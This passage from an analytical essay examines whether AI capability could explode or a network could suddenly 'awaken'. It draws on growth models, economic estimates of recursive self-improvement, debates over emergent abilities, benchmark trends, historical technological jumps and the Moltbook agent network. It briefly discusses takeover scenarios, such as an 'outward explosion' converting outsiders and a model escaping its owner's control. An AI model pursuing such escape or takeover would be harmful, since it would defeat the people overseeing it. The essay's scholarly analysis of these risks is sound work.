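I is capability, t is time, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent p describes how much each gain in capability helps with the next. If p is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. If p is 2, it improves four times as fast, and if p is 0.5, only about 1.4 times as fast.

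If p is below 1, capability keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. If p is exactly 1, the percentage growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. The table shows three examples, starting from I = 1 with c = 1.

| Time | p = 0.5, so I = (1 + t/2)² | p = 1, so I = e^t | p = 2, so I = 1/(1 − t) |
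|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |

Suppose one unit of time is ten years. After one year, the three curves are within 1% of one another. After two and a half years they are at 1.27, 1.28 and 1.33, a gap of about 5%, and nobody can measure the capability of an AI system that precisely. Researchers also have to estimate c from the same data, which makes the curves even easier to confuse. This is one reason early measurements can't easily rule a sudden takeoff in or out.

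The equation describes only growth from some starting level. If I starts at zero and p is 1 or more, I stays at zero. The equation also assumes that something keeps turning capability into further improvement. In practice, that means a research effort with staff, computers and a budget. An internet that nobody is trying to make intelligent has no obvious equivalent.

### How long one round takes

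Probably nobody in the field expects a real machine to reach infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord treats the infinite value as a sign that the model must break down before growth becomes infinite, as physicists often do with infinities in their models. Growth might level off at some limit, but if that limit is very high, the curve could still be a good guide to an enormous rise.

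Ord's main concern is the "generation time", the time one round of recursive self-improvement takes. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas companies build one model after another. If every round takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite by any given date, because only a limited number of rounds, each with a finite gain, fit in before it.

Capability can still become very large. If each generation adds the square of its own capability, the step-by-step version of p = 2, then capability starting at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. At six months per generation, this takes two and a half years.

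Improvement can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a case in 1985. If AI systems do the research that doubles computer speeds, each doubling also makes the researchers twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and the infinite series is over after four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short, since factories need time to make new chips.

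To awaken into superintelligence in a single night, the network would have to complete many rounds of self-improvement or gain an enormous amount from one. Rounds that require new chips or a newly trained model can take months or years. An AI could rewrite the software around it much faster, but the gains from doing so may soon run out.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance and Chalmers's premises

Bostrom's version of the model, in *Superintelligence*, is a fraction:

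rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

The rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Once the system does most of its own design work, optimisation power grows in proportion to I. If recalcitrance stays the same, p is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of I, p is 0.5. Bostrom also considers a case in which recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to I, so the rate is proportional to I² and p is 2. With the same design effort, growth can therefore fizzle out or become explosive, depending on whether each improvement is harder or easier to find than the last.

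The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument as a series of premises in 2010:

1. There will be AI of roughly human level before long.
2. If there is, AI beyond human level will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI beyond human level, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse will follow soon after.

He adds "absent defeaters" to each premise, since a disaster or a decision to stop could interrupt the sequence. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so all three premises could be true without anything sudden happening.

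Chalmers's second premise relies on people creating AI by a method they can extend, such as better programming. Having children also creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend that method to produce a superintelligence. The third premise rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than most people and helped produce the computer, while most people designed nothing important.

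Riley Harris's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* describes two objections to this example from David Thorstad, the philosopher who wrote *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. First, Turing is a single case from the early days of computing, which can't show that the thesis always holds. Second, some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design the computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Both objections are good, but Chalmers's conclusion only requires the thesis to hold for enough generations to get from a human to his third level.

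### More speed or more intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of intelligence, accepts most of Chalmers's analysis but asks what would explode. He distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources increase rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises far beyond the human level. Solomonoff's series of ever-shorter doublings is a speed explosion because it gives the researchers more time to think without improving their thoughts.

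Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world. If its computers sped up both the minds and their surroundings, the inhabitants would notice nothing. People outside would soon find the activity too fast to follow. They might not recognise it as intelligent, because efficiently compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

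In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, the software society turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and outsiders can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, it turns more and more matter into computers, until it ends or "converts" the lives of everyone outside. These two outcomes resemble the two endings of the awakening story, and Hutter lists "the awakening of the Internet" among the major paths to a singularity. However, he assumes minds that can already build better successors, so his analysis doesn't explain how a network would come to have such a mind.

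The computer scientist Toby Walsh similarly argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017) that a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a good objection to expecting superintelligence from faster hardware alone. It is weaker against a loop that starts with human-level researchers, because a competent scientist who could do a century's work in a year would probably discover a great deal.

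Walsh also argues that the ability to do a task well is different from the ability to improve at it. People have long been intelligent without learning to redesign their own brains. But AI companies now use their models to do AI research, so they can measure how well a model can improve AI.

Walsh's objection about diminishing returns is harder to answer. If the first round of improvement adds 10% to a system's original intelligence, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the total gain will never exceed 20%, even if the rounds continue forever. Whether returns diminish that fast is an empirical question. Walsh doesn't rule out superhuman machines, but he doubts that they must arrive through a runaway process.

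### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad holds that accelerating growth over a long period is an extraordinary claim, so people should consider it unlikely until its supporters produce very good evidence. He thinks history is evidence against it, because ideas become harder to find. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his paper, reports that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

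He finds the same pattern in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bostrom argued that roughly constant effort had sustained this doubling, which would mean recalcitrance falls as systems improve. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. By one leading estimate, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

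Thorstad is right about the history, but his figure doesn't rule out an explosion. Chips went through about 21 doublings in those years, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. If AI systems did the research, and their number doubled with each doubling of chip capacity, research effort would grow much faster than the difficulty. Each doubling would take about 57% as long as the previous one, and if the first took two years, the whole series would be over in less than five. In the growth equation, p would be about 1.8. A commenter on the Forum made the same point in general terms, saying that progress can accelerate even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last.

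This calculation assumes that progress requires only research labour, but Thorstad next objects that a single bottleneck can hold up everything else. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, the whole job would go only ten times faster. Making the AI more capable wouldn't help until it could also do the last 10%. Chip factories, electricity and long experiments could all be bottlenecks.

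Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reserves.

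The chess result depends partly on the units. Ord points out that the Elo rating, the usual measure of chess strength, is logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning. Neither scale is the true one, so saying that intelligence grows "linearly" means little without a reason for choosing that scale. This reply doesn't help with weather forecasts, where a supporter of the explosion can say only that twice as much hardware also runs twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is any cleverer.

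Another Forum commenter asked why the growth has to last, since a few days might be enough. Someone defending the paper replied that a short burst would resemble the growth of the human population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The commenter answered that the break comes when humans stop being the most intelligent agents. The commenter seems right where human safety is concerned, because a week-long burst is still dangerous if it ends far above the human level. People may also be able to manage a process that accelerates for decades, if they can keep up with it.

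Some defenders deny that accelerating growth is extraordinary. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson expected that superhuman machines might shorten the doubling time to a month or even a week. The two earlier accelerations make a third less surprising, but two is a small sample, and world economic growth has not sped up since the 1960s.

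### How strong the loop is now

Arguments about drugs and transistors are a poor substitute for measuring the loop itself. Nine economists attempt this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power, which corresponds to p above 1. In their model this happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

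- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has grown about as fast, so they set this number at 1.
- **The research value of capability.** This is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They have almost no direct evidence for it.
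- **The capability gained from better algorithms.** They estimate this at about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency raises the score by about seven points.

For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the middle number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a recent survey Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude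 that the loop is not yet strong enough.

This conclusion is fragile. The economists cite other researchers' estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. They also cite an estimate of 2.5-fold growth for the largest models, which would raise the threshold to about 18%. The 9% is itself an average over a period in which the value of AI to researchers was probably rising. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

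An acceleration might also be limited to certain tasks. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, and some of these leave little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until it depends on something AI can't yet improve.

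### What the companies report

Anthropic published its own measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. According to Anjaly Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index rates research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means Claude could do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the work fully autonomously. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages.

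The index measures the share of the work Claude does, not the speed of research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people have to supervise and correct it. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold speed-up, which is compatible with a rapidly rising index. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck at the company.

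OpenAI's figures have a similar limitation. Willison (2026) describes a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Researchers presumably wouldn't use the agents so heavily if they were useless, but spending doesn't measure the results of their research.

METR ran a more direct test in July, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, with each 1% gain taking roughly 16 hours of work. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and let them spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because the easy improvements had already been made, but a self-sustaining loop would have to keep working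 beyond that point.

None of these figures demonstrates a self-improvement loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes research assistance from recursive self-improvement, in which the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. To observe recursive self-improvement, researchers would have to follow several generations of models and check whether each one shortened the work on its successor. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to "either detect or rule out" in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

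### The September 2026 warning

On 28 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 other researchers published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who both wrote in a personal capacity. The researchers define the explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less, which is much more modest than Good's version and easier to test. The Korean news site iNews24 reports that they think AI could mostly automate even months-long AI research projects within two years.

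*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, as summarized on GovAI's site, bases its argument mainly on the size of the research workforce. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems today. Companies can run many copies of an AI system that does research, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions more people. These copies would help build better successors, and the workforce would grow again. According to the summary, the evidence is preliminary, but this loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. The Greek magazine InfoCom reports that the researchers also accept that hardware limits, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent the explosion.

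Whether improvement runs away depends mainly on how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. A million copies would still have to share the chips they use for experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The extra labour could produce an explosion if clever researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. Otherwise, most of the copies will be waiting for computing time. Two of the nine economists had earlier tried to estimate how well labour can replace experimental computing, but their results were inconclusive.

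Hinton and colleagues want governments to place auditors inside AI companies, require reports on how much research AI does, and be able to limit how fast capabilities increase. Like Stuart Russell's and Bostrom's proposals, these measures presuppose that the AI has a developer. If the explosion happened exactly as the paper describes, it would show that capability can rise abruptly, but it would not be an example of a mind that nobody set out to build.

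## Do AI abilities arrive suddenly?

Suddenness is the part of the awakening story that researchers can already measure, at least in the AI models that companies train. They can test models of increasing size, or models released over several years, and check whether an ability improves gradually or suddenly.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported many sudden jumps in ability. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As model size increases, scores on tests of such an ability stay at the level of guessing and then rise sharply. The researchers described this as a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as water freezing.

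Versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 got almost nothing right on a simple arithmetic test until they had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, three families of models did no better than chance with around 10 billion parameters but much better with 70 to 280 billion.

Another test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design or training method was the cause. Google later trained a model of broadly the same kind with 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance, so GPT-3's developers had underestimated what size alone could do. A company might likewise train a somewhat larger model and find that it has a dangerous skill nobody expected.

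### Ten steps in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Tests often give a point only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets L steps right in a row with probability p^L. For a task with ten steps, the results are:

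| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The model in the first row already gets most steps right, but it looks almost useless on a chart that scores only whole answers. In the later rows it becomes steadily more reliable, which looks like a sudden breakthrough on the same chart. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors aren't really independent, but the formula still roughly reproduces the published jumps.

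They tested this explanation by having models in the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, scores jumped as the models got larger. When they counted how much of each answer was wrong, the same answers improved smoothly. They also asked many more questions and found that even the smallest models were sometimes right. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred-question test.

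In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give full marks or none. Schaeffer and colleagues also made an ability seem to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They noticed that small models assigned higher probabilities to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. They didn't think strict scoring was the whole explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers. But multiple-choice scoring is also all or nothing. A model gets no credit for raising the probability of the right option from 10% to 30% if it still gives another option a higher probability.

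A sudden jump in how often an AI gets whole answers right can matter even if its progress on each step is smooth. A computer program with one bad line in ten may not run at all, so for the person who needs the program, the ability arrives late and quickly. People who measure the individual steps can still see it coming.

### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists didn't think this reply had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, then tested models at successive stages of training on the MMLU exam and a similar one in Chinese. Ordinary accuracy and two scores that give partial credit all improved only after the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, fell below a certain point.

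Most studies train one model of each size, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting values. One task was to add numbers longer than any the model had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the task and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful models mostly grew gradually.

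Suppose, for illustration, that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs succeed at five increasing model sizes. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might see three failures and then two successes, and conclude that the ability requires the fourth size. Another laboratory might see its first success at the second size. Both would see a jump, but neither would have found the minimum size, because some runs succeed even at the smallest. Zhao and colleagues found that a model does need some minimum size before any run succeeds, but that it is well below the size at which most runs succeed.

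The two groups remained separate under partial-credit scoring. The split also appeared in an experiment with models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a model 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did about as well as guessing or better. This was a modest breakthrough, since most of the successful copies had only learned to answer in the multiple-choice format.

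Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of sudden gains in ability. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability typically appeared between consecutive saved copies of the model, less than 1% of training apart. It appeared at different times in different runs, and some of the smaller models never acquired it.

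Language models use "attention" to determine which earlier words matter for predicting the next one. The jump came when the model learned to attend to the right earlier place in the sequence. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 components from a copy of the model that had the ability and imposed them on the copy saved just before it. The earlier copy's performance rose most of the way to the later one's, which is good evidence that a real change inside the model caused the jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training.

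Researchers still disagree about whether AI abilities arrive suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes an analysis of twelve tests, none of which showed the classic sharp transition, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness contested. The best evidence for real jumps comes from small models and narrow skills, such as copying a pattern.

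Different skills also appear at different times, so a model that acquires thousands of them can improve smoothly overall. A network would have to acquire a vast number of skills almost at once to become superintelligent overnight. That could happen if they all depended on one missing skill, much like Bostrom's missing ingredient, but none of these experiments found a skill with such wide effects.

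### One change of pace

Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index to track how fast the best models improve. Its article *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

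The line has been close to straight since then. A later analysis by Epoch AI finds a steady rise of 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The largest step came early, when OpenAI's o1 beat the previous record by about 6 points in December 2024. From March 2025 to June 2026, eleven more models set records, none by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at 14 points a year. The last of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, give or take about 3 points. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, slightly above the line.

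Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several curves by how well they predict data not used to fit them. One of the curves is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Three of the four measures of progress had sped up, but a straight line followed by a steeper one described them best. This evidence suggests that AI progress sped up once and did not keep accelerating.

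The timing and cause of the change in pace are less clear. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* warns that its method looks for a single break, whereas real accelerations may be more gradual. Epoch dates the acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. A forum post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, puts it in February or March 2024, several months before the first reasoning model. If the earlier date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole cause.

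The index also has no natural unit. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and nobody knows whether going from 150 to 160 takes as large an improvement in ability as going from 130 to 140. A straight line on this scale might be a curve on another, though rescaling would not turn a series of small steps into one huge jump.

### Tasks longer than the test

METR's time horizon has a natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. According to Globaia, an educational site, the horizon grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, or about fifteen doublings in seven years. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected an error that had inflated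 the recent values by up to 20%.

The ten-step example helps explain why horizons can grow so fast. If a single mistake ruins a task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing about 7 steps. At 99%, that rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Each time errors become ten times rarer, the model can handle tasks about ten times longer. The horizon can therefore grow exponentially without any leap in the model's reliability.

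METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The best models now complete most of the tasks in the collection, so the estimate depends on a few very long ones and on an assumption about how success rates fall for even longer tasks. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR has to find out how long a skilled person takes to do them. For now, METR could not reliably tell a model with a horizon of 30 hours from one with a horizon of 300, so a sudden jump at the top of the scale might look like ordinary progress.

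### A smooth index and an abrupt test

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, shows a much more abrupt change. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. People can solve all of the environments. The foundation's results for three models look very different from their scores on Epoch's index:

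| Model | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at the March launch | 155.0 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 161.6 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 167 | 62.7% |

Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 score sixtyfold but did not set a record on the index, because Claude Fable 5 had scored higher on it in June.

The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used features OpenAI had designed to help the model handle a long record of its own play. Comparing July's 30.16% with that 99.9% would credit the model with gains that came from the harness.

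The index and the test can both be accurate. Epoch's method gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness k, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

As a model's capability rises, its score on a test follows an S-shaped curve. On an invented test with a difficulty of 165 and a steepness of 0.5, for example, a model at 155 on the index scores 0.7%, one at 160 scores 8%, one at 165 scores 50%, and one at 170 scores 92%. If capability rises steadily by 15 points a year, the test goes from almost impossible to nearly solved in one year. An index smooths this out because it combines many tests, and only a few are on the steep part of their curves at any time. The others are too easy or too hard to distinguish the best models.

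ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster than in this example. The test may have a steeper curve, or developers may have worked especially hard on this kind of problem once the test was public. Either way, one dangerous skill could improve suddenly even if an index rises smoothly, and a leap on one test does not amount to a leap in general ability. The scores rose fast enough to fit the awakening story, but they went from almost zero to a level still below people's.

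### A chart that could only be smooth

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, takes the record up to late 2025 as evidence against an intelligence explosion, finding "no phase transition, no inflection point". His main chart shows loss falling along a smooth line from 2012 to 2025. But he explains that he calculated the line from the growth of computing power and a scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from computing power), not from test results. Both are smooth, so the line would have been smooth even if models had suddenly gained new abilities.

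His other chart does use test results. The yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi reads this as diminishing returns, but the gains had to shrink because the best models were already scoring around 90% and the maximum is 100%.

El Louadi's data end in the third quarter of 2025. His claim of "no inflection point" was already too strong by then, because Epoch's index began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024. The ARC-AGI-3 results came later and show how quickly a model can gain one ability. None of this contradicts his narrower claim that no AI system had kept improving itself without people directing the work. Epoch's index has also risen in a straight line since 2024, which fits his picture of rapid but continuous progress better than it fits an explosion.

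### Sudden jumps in older technologies

AI is a young field, so researchers have also looked at how often other technologies advanced suddenly. The research group AI Impacts (2019) started with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, last substantially updated in 2020, examines 38 trends in 21 areas, including ship size, bridge length and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

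AI Impacts extended each past trend forward and calculated how many years early each new record came. Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. If an invention now raises it to 800, that is a hundred years of progress in five, so the new record is 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump "substantial" if it was worth more than ten years of progress and "large" if it was worth more than a hundred. A jump was "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand well outside it.

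They found 88 substantial jumps, in 20 of the 38 trends. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, and 12 of the trends contained at least one of these. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten:

- the Pyramid of Djoser;
- the steamship Great Eastern;
- the first working transatlantic telegraph cable, and the second;
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic;
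- the George Washington Bridge;
- nuclear weapons;
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War;
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile;
- a superconductor that worked at an unusually warm temperature.

These counts exaggerate how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 other technologies, and its author expected only about 4 to meet the stricter standard. AI Impacts also examined two AI trends, chess program strength and image recognition error rates, and found no substantial jump in either.

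Some of the jumps resemble the ten-step example. Ocean liners had held the record for crossing the Atlantic, and their speed grew slowly. Aeroplanes were improving faster but couldn't fly the roughly 1,600 miles across nonstop. When they first could, in 1919, the crossing speed jumped to about four times the liners' record, though aircraft speed hadn't risen unusually that year. Grace thinks an observer who followed rocket speeds could similarly have foreseen the jump from intercontinental missiles.

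The size of a jump also depends on what people measure and what trend they compare it with. The first Atlantic cable was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if they were growing hyperbolically. The jump to nuclear weapons is harder to attribute to such choices. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to TNT had risen from around 0.5 to 2, and the first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500.

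Even the leap to nuclear weapons offers little support for an accidental awakening, because it came from a deliberate project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The other nine jumps also came from people who were trying to build something or, in the case of the superconductor, looking for it. These results show only that deliberate work sometimes succeeds abruptly, though AI Impacts studied mostly inventions and so was unlikely to find many accidents.

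### The limits of a trend line

A steady trend can also end abruptly, as it did with superconductors. The first one, discovered in 1911, worked at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, and the record temperature rose gradually for 75 years. Theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 degrees. In 1986 researchers found a new kind of material that worked at around that limit, and the following year a related one worked above 90. A forecaster who extended the trend would have been about right for decades and then badly wrong. The present trend on Epoch's index has lasted two years, and the feedback from AI research to AI progress may still strengthen.

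*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a straight line that has held for years will often continue for another year or two, but that we can't predict from its height what will happen in the world. Even if Epoch's index reaches 180 on schedule, nobody knows whether a model that scores 180 could run a company or escape its owner's control. Researchers would have to test for those abilities directly.

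All the recent scores in this record belong to models that companies trained on purpose. The companies chose the designs, paid for the computing power and in many cases aimed at the skills the tests measure. Rapid gains are about as likely if networks can wake up by accident as if they can't, so the likelihood ratio for the accidental version of the story is close to 1. Better models could make patchwork AGI more likely by giving a group more capable members, but the index, the time horizon and ARC-AGI-3 score models one at a time.

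## What networks of AI agents have done so far

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic-based communities called "submolts", comment on one another's posts, and vote them up or down. People can read the site but aren't supposed to post on it. Researchers could now study a public network of more than 100,000 agents for signs of a collective intelligence greater than that of its members.

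Some people thought they saw such signs immediately. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. In posts on the site, agents debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and seemed to invent a private language. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's work on AI, called it one of the most "incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) describes other observers speaking of a possible "liftoff" for AI agents.

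The growth didn't last. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers the site's first eight months, with data on about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from roughly 185,000 active agents. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. By early October, only a few tens of new agents were joining each day. These counts measure popularity, so the early growth wasn't evidence of a sudden rise in the agents' abilities, and the decline doesn't show that they became less capable.

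### Who was writing

People were behind much of what looked like agents acting by themselves. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz also found that the site had left its database unprotected, and the news site 404 Media found that this let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed on the site.

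Ning Li tried to measure this human involvement from the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes each agent at set intervals to check the site. An agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, but a person can tell it to post at any time. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% human-influenced, and the rest in between.

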